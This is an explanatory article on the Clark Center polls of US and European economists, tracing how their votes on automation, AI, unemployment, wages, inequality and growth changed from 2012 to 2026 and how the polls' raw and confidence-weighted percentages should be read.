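# How economists' views on automation and AI changed across the Clark Center polls, 2012 to 2026

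## What are the Clark Center polls, and how should their percentages be read?

The Clark Center polls are short, regular surveys of prominent academic economists in the United States and Europe. The Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets, at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, sends a standing panel of professors one to four statements on a current topic. Each professor agrees, disagrees or votes "uncertain", and the Center publishes each panelist's name and vote online with the results. The Center was formerly called the Initiative on Global Markets (IGM), so the name "IGM panels" appears in older articles.

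The panels have voted on statements about automation since 2012 and about artificial intelligence since 2017. Some of the statements concern jobs, and others concern wages, inequality or economic growth. Together, the votes are a useful record of what leading economists thought about technological unemployment, meaning lasting joblessness that arises when machines replace workers faster than new jobs appear. The record is easy to misread because the Center publishes two different percentages for every answer and the wording of the statements changes from poll to poll.

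### The two panels

The US panel began in 2011. The Initiative on Global Markets (2014) said it chose senior faculty from the major areas of economics, all at "the most elite research universities" and with a keen interest in public policy. It wanted the panel to include Democrats, Republicans and independents, and both older and younger scholars. It also wanted geographic diversity, but the 45 people on the list in February 2014 came from only seven universities (Berkeley, Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford and Yale).

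The organisers argued that about 40 economists can stand for a larger population if they are a representative sample of it. Here, that population can only be economists of roughly the same rank. The organisers did not choose the panellists at random, and so many are Nobel laureates or journal editors that the panel is a poor guide to what the median economist at a state university or a central bank thinks.

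The European panel followed in 2016. According to the Initiative on Global Markets' *IGM launches new panel of top European economic experts*, it started with 50 economists from 27 universities and business schools, including Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, and the Nobel laureate Christopher Pissarides. The panel is only loosely European, since the members who voted on robots in 2017 included professors at Harvard, Stanford and Yale. The two panels now have over 80 members in total, according to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page.

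Panelists propose many of the topics, and members of the public can propose them too, but Chicago faculty decide the final text of each statement. According to the Initiative on Global Markets, the faculty usually send the panel a draft before the vote and get back a handful of suggested clarifications. This review catches some problems but not all. In February 2014, for example, William Nordhaus of Yale agreed that automation had not historically reduced US employment, but added that the statement should have been about unemployment, since otherwise one has to allow for income effects (people who grow richer may choose to work less).

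Each panelist receives the final version separately by e-mail. Chicago Booth notes that panelists may consult any resources before answering. The votes are therefore individual judgments that panelists had the chance to research.

The Initiative does not change a poll's chart after publishing it. When ten economists joined the US panel in February 2014, they answered 16 older statements, and the original members could say where they would now vote differently. The Initiative posted these later votes on its site but did not add them to the old charts. The 2012 percentages therefore reflect only the votes the panel cast that year.

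### Votes and confidence

Panelists choose from five answers: strongly disagree, disagree, uncertain, agree and strongly agree. "Uncertain" is for an economist who knows the topic and finds the evidence on that exact claim ambiguous. Someone who feels too unfamiliar with the topic to judge is supposed to vote "no opinion". "Did not answer" means only that the panelist did not vote.

Panelists don't always follow these definitions exactly. Ray Fair of Yale voted "no opinion" on a 2014 statement about technology and wages, citing the breadth of the question rather than a lack of knowledge. In the Clark Center's 2017 poll *Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Richard Thaler of Chicago voted "uncertain" on long-term unemployment and commented, "I don't understand the premise."

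Panelists who pick one of the five answers also rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and may add a short comment. Confidence is separate from the strength of the answer. For example, on the 2014 employment statement, Raj Chetty strongly agreed with a confidence of 6, while Daron Acemoglu agreed with a confidence of 9.

A panelist can therefore express doubt through the vote or the confidence score. Christian Leuz of Chicago Booth did both in the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, a 2023 poll of the European panel. Leuz voted "agree" that AI would substantially raise growth, but with a confidence of 2, citing the wide range of possible outcomes. Leuz voted "uncertain" on whether AI would do more for growth than the internet had, with a confidence of 5, being "reasonably certain that the answer is we don't know". Costas Meghir of Yale voted "uncertain" on both statements with the maximum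 confidence of 10, and Rachel Griffith of Manchester voted "uncertain" on both with a confidence of 1. Meghir was presumably sure that the evidence didn't settle either question, while Griffith seems to have had no firm view.

Darrell Duffie of Stanford described the same choice in the Clark Center's *AI and Growth* poll of early 2026. Duffie was unsure but clicked "agree" because higher income was Duffie's median scenario. A colleague with the same beliefs could reasonably have clicked "uncertain". Some of the movement between "agree" and "uncertain" from one poll to the next may therefore reflect how economists choose between the two answers rather than a change in their beliefs.

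The meaning of agreement also depends on how a statement is worded. Agreeing with the 2014 employment statement is reassuring, because the statement was that automation has *not* reduced employment. In the later unemployment polls, agreement is the pessimistic answer. The panelists' comments can add to the confusion. David Autor of MIT strongly agreed with the 2014 statement, but his comment begins "Temporarily yes. Over the long run, no", which only makes sense as an answer to the opposite question, whether automation *has* reduced employment.

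### Raw share and weighted share

The Center draws two charts for each statement. One counts heads, and its percentages are raw shares:

$$\text{raw share of an answer} = \frac{\text{panelists who gave that answer}}{\text{all panel members}}$$

The bottom line includes the people who voted "no opinion" and the people who never replied.

The other chart counts confidence. Write $c_i$ for the confidence of panelist $i$. Then

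$$\text{weighted share of an answer} = \frac{\text{sum of } c_i \text{ over panelists who gave that answer}}{\text{sum of } c_i \text{ over panelists who gave any of the five answers}}$$

Each answer is weighted only by its confidence number. "Uncertain" is one of the five answers, so an "uncertain" with a confidence of 10 counts as much as a "strongly agree" with a confidence of 10.

Three votes on the 2014 employment statement show how weighting by confidence can change a result. Nancy Stokey of Chicago strongly agreed with a confidence of 10, Duffie agreed with a confidence of 1, and Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley disagreed with a confidence of 9. If they were the whole panel, agreement would win two to one in an unweighted count. The confidences add up to 20, so Stokey carries 50% of the weight, Duffie 5% and Hoynes 45%, and agreement wins by only 55 to 45. Whether weighting is an improvement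 depends on how far one trusts the confidence ratings. Panelists rate themselves without a common standard, so one professor's 8 may not mean the same as another's.

With a full panel, the weighting usually matters less than this example suggests, and the denominator matters more. Of the 45 US panelists in February 2014, four voted "no opinion" on the employment statement and three did not answer. Even if all the remaining 38 had agreed, the raw share would have been only 84%.

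Press reports tend to skip over this. The Washington Examiner's *Economists*, a news story on that poll, put agreement at "more than three-quarters" of the economists. That is the raw share, 34 out of 45, or 76%. The confidence-weighted share, calculated from the published votes, is 88%. The 12-point gap comes entirely from leaving out the seven non-voters. Among the 38 economists who took a position, 89% agreed by simple head count, so weighting by confidence slightly lowered the figure.

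Weighting responses by confidence sometimes raises the agreement figure. On the Clark Center's *Inequality and Skills* page, total agreement is 81% raw and 88% weighted. Excluding non-respondents raises the raw figure to about 85%, and weighting by confidence adds the remaining three points or so.

The denominator problem is worse when comparing the US and European panels. Both voted on the same two statements about robots and AI in 2017. On the statement about long-term unemployment, five of the 42 US members gave no opinion or no answer, while the Clark Center lists 13 of the 50 European members as "did not answer". The raw shares for the five answers could therefore add up to 88% in the US and to no more than 74% in Europe. Comparing the raw "agree" shares would make the Europeans look less inclined to agree, partly because more of them did not answer.

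So a percentage from these polls means little unless the reader knows whether it is weighted by confidence. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* column, which accompanied the growth polls of early 2026, labels its figures as weighted. For comparisons over time or across panels, the weighted share is usually safer because it excludes panelists who did not vote, though it does not show how many did.

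### What "substantial" and "measurable" mean

Since September 2022, the Clark Center has limited its poll statements to two words for the size of an effect, "substantial" and "measurable". It defines a "substantial" effect as one big enough to "make a difference that matters for the behavior involved". An effect is "measurable" when its direction is clear, though experts might differ on whether it is substantial. The Center's *European Economic Experts Panel* page has the same notice about these terms.

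"Measurable" is a much lower bar than "substantial". An economist who expects AI to widen inequality a little can agree that the effect will be measurable but should not agree that it will be substantial. In the Clark Center's 2023 US poll on AI and the labor market, the statement on inequality was about a "measurable impact", while the one on education was about "substantially greater uncertainty" over its returns. Greater agreement with the inequality statement would therefore not show that panelists were more worried about inequality.

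The rule defines "substantial" without giving a number, and its phrase "the behavior involved" doesn't fit a growth rate or an unemployment rate well. Panelists have had to decide for themselves how large an effect must be to count. In the Clark Center's European poll of early 2026, Antonio Fatás of INSEAD called "substantial" the key word and expected growth to be higher, though not by very much. Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics cited estimates of 0.6 to 1.3 points of extra productivity growth and called that "significant". The two may not disagree much about the economy, even though they describe the effect differently.

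The rule also doesn't specify the baseline. Two members of the European panel raised this in 2023, when the statement was that AI would lead to a substantial increase in growth rates. John Vickers of Oxford assumed that "increase" meant relative to a world without AI. Jan Eeckhout of UPF Barcelona thought higher growth was certain on that reading but uncertain relative to past decades. The two readings can lead to different answers, because if growth would otherwise have slowed, AI could add a good deal to it without raising it above its past rate.

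Polls before September 2022 gave no common definition, so each panelist had to decide what "substantially" meant in the 2017 statement on long-term unemployment.

### The polls on automation and AI

These are the polls that bear on jobs, wages, inequality or growth.

| Date | Panel | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | US | Technological change, skills and income inequality |
| February 2014 | US | Automation and past employment; technology and stagnant median wages |
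| September 2017 | US and Europe | Robots, AI and long-term unemployment; whether the gains could compensate the losers |
| 2023 | US and Europe | AI and growth in income per head; AI compared with the internet |
| 2023 | US and Europe | AI and high-skilled workers' earnings, returns to education, income inequality |
| Early 2026 | US and Europe | AI and growth in income per head over ten years |
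| Early 2026 | Europe | AI and unemployment over ten years |
| May 2026 | US | AI and unemployment, high-skilled workers' earnings, returns to education |

The Economic Society of Australia's *National Economic Panel* put the 2017 statements to its own economists, changing only the place, from advanced countries to Australia. In early 2026 the US and European panels voted on the same growth statement in the same week, but only the European panel voted on the companion statement about unemployment. The US panel voted on a somewhat differently worded unemployment statement on 13 May 2026. The other two statements in that May poll repeat ones from 2023 exactly.

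The Center has polled on AI more widely than the table shows. Its *Science Technology Innovation* page also lists polls on market power in digital markets, the European Union's AI Act, and whether a country that banned ChatGPT would harm its own innovation. An earlier pair of polls was about whether autonomous cars would do as much for welfare as smartphones had. A 2025 European poll was closer to the subject. It included the statement that creative destruction, the process in which innovation keeps displacing existing jobs and firms, has contributed substantially to growth, but it concerned innovation in general. The May 2026 poll is the most recent in the table. The US polls on the Center's panel page in late November 2026 cover topics such as Social Security, defense spending and city-owned grocery stores, and none concerns AI.

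## What did the panels say about jobs and unemployment?

The panels have voted on four statements about automation and jobs. In 2014 the US panel agreed almost unanimously that automation had not reduced employment in the past. In 2017 it split over whether robots and AI would raise long-term unemployment, though more members agreed than disagreed. In May 2026 few US panelists predicted that AI would substantially raise unemployment, and most were unsure. The European panel also voted on the 2017 statement and, in late 2025, on a similar one about AI.

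### February 2014: the historical record

Panelists in the Clark Center's February 2014 US poll, *Robots*, voted on the statement "Advancing automation has not historically reduced employment in the United States." Of the 45 members, eight strongly agreed, 26 agreed, three were uncertain and one disagreed. Agreement was therefore 76% raw and 88% weighted, as discussed earlier. The rest of the weighted vote was 8% uncertain and about 4% opposed.

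Nancy Stokey of Chicago gave the bluntest argument for the majority. If automation had been reducing employment over the last two centuries, Stokey wrote, "almost no one would be working anymore." This is a good argument against the idea that machines steadily use up a fixed stock of jobs. It doesn't rule out long periods in which particular groups of workers lose out, and the majority didn't claim that it did. Their near-consensus was about the total number of jobs over the long run. David Autor of MIT strongly agreed, noting that labor force participation (the share of adults who work or look for work) had risen through most of the 20th century. Larry Samuelson of Yale agreed but warned of "significant displacement" and costly adjustments. Robert Shimer of Chicago strongly agreed about net employment and added that some workers had lost their jobs to automation.

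Caroline Hoxby of Stanford agreed with a lower confidence of 5. Hoxby thought automation's total effect on employment was hard to isolate because it works through the whole economy as prices, incomes and demand adjust. Abhijit Banerjee of MIT had a similar worry but voted "uncertain", with a confidence of 8. Banerjee thought it was hard to find evidence for or against the claim that automation had lowered the overall demand for labor. Employment could have grown for other reasons, such as a rising population, even if automation was holding it back.

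Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley cast the only vote against, with a confidence of 9 and no comment. Hoynes, Banerjee and Liran Einav of Stanford, who was also uncertain, were among the ten economists who joined the panel that month. Seven of the ten newcomers agreed, compared with 27 of the 28 longer-standing members who took a position. The panel is small enough that the choice of members affects how unanimous the profession looks.

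### September 2017: robots, AI and long-term unemployment

The next statement was that growing use of robots and AI would probably "increase substantially" how many people in advanced countries were out of work for long stretches, assuming that labor market institutions and job training did not change.

The US panel split three ways. According to the Clark Center page, one of the 42 members strongly agreed, 15 agreed, 12 were uncertain, eight disagreed and one strongly disagreed. The other five had no opinion or did not answer.

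| US panel, September 2017 | Votes | Raw share | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree | 16 | 38% | 43% |
| Uncertain | 12 | 29% | 31% |
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 9 | 21% | 26% |

Weighting by confidence made little difference beyond removing the five non-voters, because the three camps were about equally confident. The average confidence rating among those who took a position was 5.3, compared with 6.8 for the 2014 statement, as expected for a forecast rather than a statement about the past.

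Some panelists who agreed still thought that policy could prevent or limit mass joblessness. Angus Deaton of Princeton agreed with a confidence of 8, "not because it must" happen, but because he expected governments would not adopt the policies needed to prevent it. Samuelson also agreed with a confidence of 8, but thought that appropriate institutions and retraining could do a lot to limit the effect.

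Autor disagreed, writing that long-term unemployment of this kind was "not impossible" but that there was so far no sign that this time was different. William Nordhaus of Yale cast the only "strongly disagree" vote, with a confidence of 9, and said it applied "for at least the next 20 years", or until about 2037. After that, Nordhaus thought, the answer would depend on how AI developed. Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley expected plenty of jobs needing compassion, communication and intuition to remain.

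The panelists also drew different conclusions from the same research. Michael Greenstone of Chicago agreed with the statement, citing work by Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo that suggested a long period of adjustment. Acemoglu voted "uncertain", commenting that recent research had found that industrial robots reduce employment, but that AI and more mature robots could have different effects. They probably disagreed about how far evidence on factory robots applies to other machines.

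Some panelists voted differently but seemed to expect much the same outcome. Oliver Hart of Harvard was among the 43% who agreed, but he wrote that unemployment might rise at first and "maybe not long-term". José Scheinkman of Columbia was among the 31% who voted "uncertain", and he thought history pointed to a relatively short-lived increase.

Of the 16 economists who agreed in 2017, 12 had also agreed in 2014 that automation had not reduced US employment. Deaton had agreed strongly. These answers are consistent, because an economist can think that workers in the past eventually found other jobs and still expect future machines to leave many people out of work for long periods, especially if training and institutions don't adapt. The 2014 result was therefore not a good measure of how worried the panel was about the future.

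### The European panel in 2017

The European panel was also split on the 2017 statement. The Chicago Booth Review article *If Robots Take Our Jobs, Will They Make It Up to Us?* describes panelists as "divided" and reports that nearly a quarter of the panel was uncertain, but it does not give exact shares for agreement and disagreement. If "nearly a quarter" is a share of all 50 members, about 12 were uncertain. Since 13 members did not answer, that would be roughly a third of those who did, close to the US figure.

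Christopher Pissarides of the London School of Economics, who won the Nobel prize for work on unemployment, strongly disagreed with the statement. He expected jobs to disappear in some sectors and appear in others, and pointed out that such shifts are common "without large unemployment hikes". Jordi Galí, a macroeconomist in Barcelona, agreed with the statement, reasoning that unemployment must rise in the short run unless overall demand is growing fast enough to reabsorb the displaced workers. Luigi Guiso of the Einaudi Institute in Rome was uncertain how far other innovations would absorb displaced workers.

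Galí and Pissarides may have been thinking of different time spans, since the statement didn't specify one. Per Krusell of Stockholm combined the two views, commenting that unemployment could perhaps rise in the short run but that employment responds to the supply of labor, so "there will be jobs". Richard Portes of London Business School thought unemployment depended on macroeconomic policy. On that view, a government or central bank can prevent lasting joblessness by keeping demand high, regardless of how much work is automated.

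### Late 2025: the European panel on AI

None of the Center's 2023 polls about AI, including the one on the labor market, had a statement on unemployment. The panels therefore did not vote on AI and unemployment in the first three years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The European panel returned to the subject in a poll listed as "AI, Growth, and Jobs". Panelists voted on the statement that adopting AI "will lead to a substantial increase in the unemployment rates" of the US and Western Europe over the next ten years. Details in the Clark Center column written that week place the vote in late 2025. The column refers to 1995 as thirty years ago and to a stock market that had risen about 15% "this year" despite a lengthy government shutdown.

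The US panel's Clark Center poll that week covered only growth. The column on the two polls compares the panels' growth forecasts but has no percentages for the European panel's unemployment vote, so that vote cannot be part of a numerical trend.

Forty-two of the 49 European members answered, and nine of them commented on unemployment. Five of the nine said they were unsure or that the effect was uncertain. The nine may not be typical, so their comments are weak evidence about all 42 votes, but they do show what members disagreed about.

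Panelists differed on how much weight to give history. Olivier Blanchard wrote on the Clark Center page that "we really do not know" and that history might not be a guide this time. Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics relied on history, and saw little in theory or data to link productivity growth, or automation in the long run, with higher unemployment.

Other panelists were more concerned with what happens while workers change jobs. Patrick Honohan of Trinity College Dublin expected a major restructuring of the labor market to raise frictional unemployment (joblessness among people between jobs) within the ten years. Christian Leuz of Chicago Booth also thought unemployment could rise during the transition, but wrote that the long-run effect depends on whether AI leads to new kinds of labor-intensive work. Jan Pieter Krahnen of Frankfurt thought job changes, such as moves from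 administrative to service jobs, would be more common than unemployment.

Franklin Allen of Imperial College London saw considerable uncertainty about how many workers AI would replace, because it makes mistakes and someone has to check its output. Jean-Pierre Danthine of the Paris School of Economics thought the effect on jobs would depend on taxation. Aging societies will need many semi-public jobs, and he thought governments could pay for them if they managed to tax the higher incomes of workers whom AI makes more productive.

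### May 2026: the US panel on AI

In May 2026 the US panel voted on whether the use of AI will bring "a substantial increase in the unemployment rates" of advanced countries within ten years. The only differences from the European version are that the statement has "use" instead of "adoption" and covers advanced countries in general.

Duncan Weldon, an economist and journalist, reported the result in the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026). When responses were weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, 9% agreed, 23% disagreed and 2% strongly disagreed. Weldon listed no strong agreement and gave only weighted figures. Forty-one of the 45 panel members responded, so 9% is three or four people if those who agreed were about as confident as their colleagues.

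Aaron Edlin of Berkeley thought it was "too early to know". Past innovations had not raised unemployment, Edlin wrote, but this time could be different. Eric Maskin of Harvard was sure that many jobs would disappear, but said "we don't know yet how many new ones will be created". Anil Kashyap of Chicago Booth had "low conviction" but observed that unemployment did not seem to be rising, and saw forces pushing in both directions. Kashyap had said much the same in 2017, predicting that robots and AI would "destroy a lot of jobs" and also create many.

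Several panelists gave reasons why AI might displace workers without raising unemployment much. Chad Syverson of Chicago Booth expected AI to substantially harm certain occupations but thought that slow adoption and offsetting effects elsewhere would soften the overall impact. Scheinkman thought that lower demand for certain kinds of workers would raise unemployment where wages are rigid, but would lead to lower or stagnant pay where wages can fall. Iván Werning of MIT thought unemployment was more likely where displaced workers receive generous unemployment benefits.

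Acemoglu was more pessimistic. He took "use of AI" to mean the way companies now design and deploy it, and argued that a "pro-worker" path would avoid such unemployment but that companies are not following it.

Weldon found the uncertainty understandable, because the answer depends on how AI develops, how quickly it spreads, how firms and workers respond and what governments do. But the answer depended just as much on these things in 2017, when only 31% of the weighted vote was uncertain. In an August version of the column for the Chicago Booth Review, *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026), Weldon concluded that even the experts would have to "wait and see".

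### From agreement to uncertainty

On these two US forecasts, the weighted shares moved as follows:

| Weighted share, US panel | September 2017 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree that unemployment will rise | 43% | 9% |
| Uncertain | 31% | about 66% |
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 26% | 25% |

Between 2017 and 2026, agreement fell by 34 points and uncertainty roughly doubled, while disagreement hardly changed. The panel was much less willing to predict higher unemployment in 2026, but no more willing to rule it out. Among weighted responses that either agreed or disagreed, the share agreeing fell from about 63% to about 26%.

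Banerjee, the only panelist to strongly agree in 2017, and Nordhaus, the only one to strongly disagree, did not answer in 2026. Their absence does not explain this shift, because agreement in 2017 would still have been 43% without their votes.

Thirteen of the 16 economists who agreed in 2017 responded again in 2026. Agreement in 2026 was only 9%, so most of the 13 must have changed their answers, unless they agreed with very little confidence. Comments from two of them also suggest a change of view. Steven Kaplan of Chicago Booth agreed in 2017, with a confidence of 3, but in 2026 expected higher productivity to bring more employment over time. Hart, who had also agreed in 2017, predicted substantial dislocation in 2026 but thought people would find other jobs.

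The panels voted on different claims, however. The 2017 statement was about whether robots and AI would increase the number of people out of work for long periods. It had no deadline, and panelists had to assume that institutions and job training would not adapt. The 2026 statement was about AI's effect on the overall unemployment rate within ten years, without that assumption. An economist could therefore have agreed with the first statement and voted "uncertain" on the second without changing their mind.

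## What did they say about wages, inequality and growth?

The panels were more willing to predict changes in pay than a rise in unemployment. In the US panel's weighted vote in May 2026, about half agreed that AI would hurt the earnings of many high-skilled workers, but only 9% agreed that it would substantially raise unemployment. Since 2023, members of both panels have mostly either agreed that AI will raise growth or been uncertain, and few have disagreed.

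Automation can harm workers without making them unemployed, since they may take worse-paid jobs or stop looking for work. Robert Shimer of Chicago disagreed with the 2017 statement on long-term unemployment because he expected wages and labor force participation to fall for some workers instead.

### Skills and inequality

In 2012, 88% of the US panel, weighted by confidence, agreed that technological change was "one of the leading reasons" US income inequality had risen over the previous three decades, because it had affected workers with some skills differently from others. That total includes the 34% who strongly agreed. Another 8% were uncertain and 4% disagreed, according to the Clark Center.

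The usual explanation is that computers and similar technologies raise the demand for educated workers. If the supply of graduates doesn't keep up with demand, employers bid up graduates' pay, and the gap between them and everyone else widens. Claudia Goldin of Harvard commented that technology was only the demand side, and that the slowdown in the supply of skills was at least as important. Daron Acemoglu of MIT also listed the supply of skills as a factor, along with trade and institutional changes.

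Some panelists doubted that technology could explain the very highest incomes. Robert Hall of Stanford pointed out that managers and financial salesmen accounted for most of the earnings growth at the top. Richard Thaler of Chicago noted that more than 1% of people have good technical skills, presumably meaning that these skills can't explain why the top 1% pulled away. Others worried about the evidence, including Caroline Hoxby of Stanford, who called technology a "residual explanation", meaning that economists attribute to it whatever other causes don't explain.

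But the statement was only that technology was one of the leading reasons, so panelists could agree and still think other causes mattered too.

### Stagnant wages

The panel was much less united in February 2014, when it voted on whether information technology and automation were "a central reason why median wages have been stagnant" over the previous decade, despite rising productivity. The median wage is what the worker in the middle of the distribution earns. Of the 45 members, 15 agreed, 13 were uncertain and nine disagreed. Weighted by the confidence ratings on the Clark Center page, about 43% agreed, 30% were uncertain and 28% disagreed.

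An economist could accept the 2012 statement and reject this one, because technology can widen inequality by raising pay at the top without holding back pay in the middle. Steven Kaplan of Chicago Booth voted "uncertain". He thought that IT and automation had helped the top 1%, but that their effect on the median was unclear compared with the effects of the financial crisis and government policy. Angus Deaton of Princeton had seen "excellent evidence" for the inequality claim, but strongly disagreed with the one about median wages.

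Much of the split was over the word "central". David Autor of MIT agreed, naming technology and trade as probably the two largest factors. Abhijit Banerjee of MIT disagreed because there were so many other factors, including trade. Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley was uncertain, and wrote that technology was "A reason, among others". These three may have had a similar picture of the economy. Janet Currie of Princeton had a more distinct objection, which was that rising health care costs may have mattered more for the median worker. (Employers who pay more for health insurance have less left for wages.)

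### Could the winners compensate the losers?

The second statement in the September 2017 poll was that robots and AI would probably create benefits large enough that they "could be used to compensate" badly affected workers for their lost wages. Of the 37 US panelists who took a position, 11 strongly agreed, 22 agreed, four were uncertain and none disagreed. Agreement was 79% raw and 89% weighted.

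This sounds like good news for workers, but the statement was about the size of the gains and not about who gets them. If $G$ is the total benefit and $L$ is the wages that displaced workers lose, the claim is only that

$$G \geq L.$$

Suppose a new machine is worth $100 million to a company's owners and customers, and costs the company's former workers $40 million in wages. The winners could pay the workers $40 million and still be $60 million ahead. The statement is true of this machine even if the workers never receive anything. Economists use this standard, called the Kaldor–Hicks test, to judge whether a change makes the economy as a whole richer.

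Eleven of the 33 who agreed commented on whether anyone would actually compensate the losers, and none predicted that it would happen. Deaton strongly agreed with the maximum confidence of 10 and commented, "Not that they will." Autor thought the losers almost surely would not be compensated. Anil Kashyap of Chicago Booth was skeptical because of the record of trade adjustment assistance, a federal program for workers who lose their jobs to imports. Michael Greenstone of Chicago called whether the losers could be compensated a favorite academic question "of unclear real world relevance".

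Several panelists also saw problems with compensation. Oliver Hart of Harvard agreed that a larger economy made monetary compensation possible, but worried that people would lose self-esteem without a good job. Banerjee voted "uncertain" because he thought having a job matters even when it doesn't affect earnings. Shimer voted "strongly agree" but warned that compensating displaced workers would further reduce their employment, presumably because the payments would reduce their need to work.

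The near-unanimous vote is evidence that economists expected robots and AI to make advanced economies richer, but not that they expected displaced workers to share in the gains.

### The 2023 labor market poll

In 2023 both panels voted on three statements about the use of AI over the next ten years. These were that it would:

- reduce how much "substantial numbers" of high-skilled workers in advanced countries could earn
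- lead to "substantially greater uncertainty" about the likely returns to investment in education
- probably have a measurable impact in increasing income inequality.

The first statement reversed the older story, in which technology favored the educated. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics (LSE) argued on the European Clark Center page that AI was clearly different from earlier technologies because it would make non-routine, cognitive skills redundant, where they had replaced routine ones. Olivier Blanchard also thought the harm to high-skilled workers likely, "in contrast to earlier GPTs". (He presumably meant general purpose technologies, such as electricity, rather than chatbots.)

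Kaplan was not convinced by this kind of argument. In his comment on the US poll, he wrote that spreadsheets had increased demand for financial analysts. José Scheinkman of Columbia expected AI to spread more slowly than the hype suggested, and so to take longer to affect many skilled workers.

It was also unclear whether panelists should weigh workers' gains against other workers' losses. Read literally, the statement is true if many high-skilled workers lose, no matter how many others gain. Christopher Udry of Northwestern seems to have read it this way, since he expected AI to hurt some specialties and help others, and voted "agree", according to Chicago Booth Review's *How Will A.I. Change the Labor Market?* Kashyap was sure that some workers would lose but found the net effect, including new opportunities, harder to judge.

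### Acemoglu and Autor on inequality

Acemoglu and Autor disagreed about the third statement. Both are labor economists at MIT who have spent years studying how machines change the demand for workers.

Acemoglu agreed that AI would increase inequality. He accepted that generative AI could be a useful tool for workers without college degrees, but did not think it was on a path to become one. He thought the existing evidence was more consistent with AI mainly displacing less educated, lower-wage workers. He also thought that skilled workers could protect themselves by changing occupations and so "shift negative effects to others". For example, if AI replaces some of a law firm's junior lawyers, they may take administrative jobs that people without degrees would otherwise have had.

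Autor thought AI was "slightly more likely to do the opposite". He expected that any high-skilled workers harmed by AI would lose ground to other workers but not become poorer. He also hoped that four-year degrees would become less necessary for well-paid work.

Blanchard and Garicano described how AI might reduce inequality, by eliminating some graduate jobs and letting people with less education do more complex work. Garicano's example was that with AI "everyone can write a decent law memo". The skill would then be less scarce, and people who already had it would command a smaller premium.

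Acemoglu and Autor disagree mostly about how companies will use AI. Autor's outcome is more likely if companies use it to help less educated workers do harder tasks, and Acemoglu's is more likely if they use it to replace those workers. Neither man was certain. Acemoglu was describing the current path, which he thought was avoidable, and Autor wrote that he "suspect[ed] (hope[d])" AI would reduce inequality.

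They could also both be partly right, because income inequality has several components. Kjetil Storesletten of Minnesota voted "uncertain" because the average pay advantage of graduates might fall while inequality among high-skilled workers rose. Jan Eeckhout of UPF Barcelona expected wider gaps between superstars and other workers, and between income from work and from capital. Autor himself allowed that AI might reduce labor's share of national income. In that case, wages could become more equal while total incomes became less equal, since people with high incomes own most of the capital.

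### What changed by May 2026?

In May 2026 the US panel voted again on identically worded statements about high-skilled earnings and education. Repeated statements are the clearest test of whether opinion changed, because differences in wording can't explain a change. The Center did not repeat the inequality statement.

For 2023, Chicago Booth Review's article printed six individual votes from the two panels but no totals, so the 2026 shares can only be compared with those votes.

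| Statement | Individual votes, 2023 | US panel, May 2026, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| AI will hurt the earnings of many high-skilled workers | Udry (US) agreed; Antoinette Schoar (Europe) was uncertain | 51% agreed, 36% uncertain, 13% disagreed |
| AI will make returns to education substantially more uncertain | Judith Chevalier (US) and Christian Leuz (Europe) agreed | 69% agreed |
| AI will measurably increase income inequality | Acemoglu (US) agreed; Storesletten (Europe) was uncertain | Not repeated |

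Six votes are far too few to show whether either panel's overall view changed. Comments from panelists who wrote about the same statement both times are more useful, though only a handful did.

Acemoglu's view on earnings hardly changed. In 2023 he saw no evidence that AI would successfully take over high-skilled tasks, and in 2026 he voted "uncertain" because the evidence "outside of coding is scant", according to the Clark Center's column on the poll. Larry Samuelson of Yale became more certain. In 2023 he wrote that AI "may" depress the earnings of many highly skilled workers, and in 2026 that it "will" decrease the earnings potential of a substantial number of jobs. Both times he expected new opportunities elsewhere.

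Acemoglu seems to have changed his mind about education. In 2023 he thought higher education would most likely remain protected from AI. By 2026, according to the Clark Center page, he considered the statement true even if AI did no harm to high-skilled workers, because it was creating "huge uncertainty" about jobs and about how students learn. Chevalier, of Yale, said much the same thing in both years, that specialized professional training had become the riskier investment, and in 2026 she gave law school as an example.

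Chevalier's comments also suggest why more of the panel agreed about education than about earnings. She agreed in 2026 that many high-skilled workers would lose out, but found it "tricky to tell WHICH workers". A student choosing a degree faces the same problem. The return to education can become less predictable even if the average return stays the same or rises. In 2023, Schoar, of MIT, expected AI to raise the average return while making it vary more between fields and people.

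The panelists who looked at current data in 2026 reported different effects. Scheinkman, who had expected slow adoption in 2023, wrote that demand for workers entering the labor force had dropped in many sectors affected by AI. Chad Syverson of Chicago Booth thought AI could in theory harm high-skilled earnings, but said that the early empirical work was "not showing any sign of this". Both observations could be correct, because hiring of beginners could fall before any fall in the pay of established workers.

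The poll had no statement on inequality, but Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley raised it in her comment on unemployment. She was more confident that inequality would rise, with wages falling at the lower end, than that unemployment would rise. Her view is closer to Acemoglu's than to Autor's.

### Growth

The growth statements are about real income per head, which is a country's total income, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population. In 2023 both panels voted on whether the use of AI over the next ten years would substantially raise the growth rate of real income per head in the US and Western Europe "over the subsequent two decades", roughly 2033 to 2053. They also voted on whether AI's impact on growth would be substantially bigger than the internet's had been over the previous two decades. In late 2025 both panels voted on a simpler statement, that adopting AI would substantially raise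 growth over the next ten years.

| Weighted share | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Higher growth in the two decades after the next ten years (2023)** | | | |
| US | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| Europe | 42% | 53% | 5% |
| **Bigger impact than the internet (2023)** | | | |
| US | 20% | 69% | 11% |
| Europe | 15% | 76% | 9% |
| **Higher growth over the next ten years (late 2025)** | | | |
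| US | 46% | 47% | 8% |
| Europe | 44% | 50% | 6% |

The 2023 shares come from the votes on the US and European poll pages, and the late 2025 shares come from the Clark Center's *AI and Growth* column.

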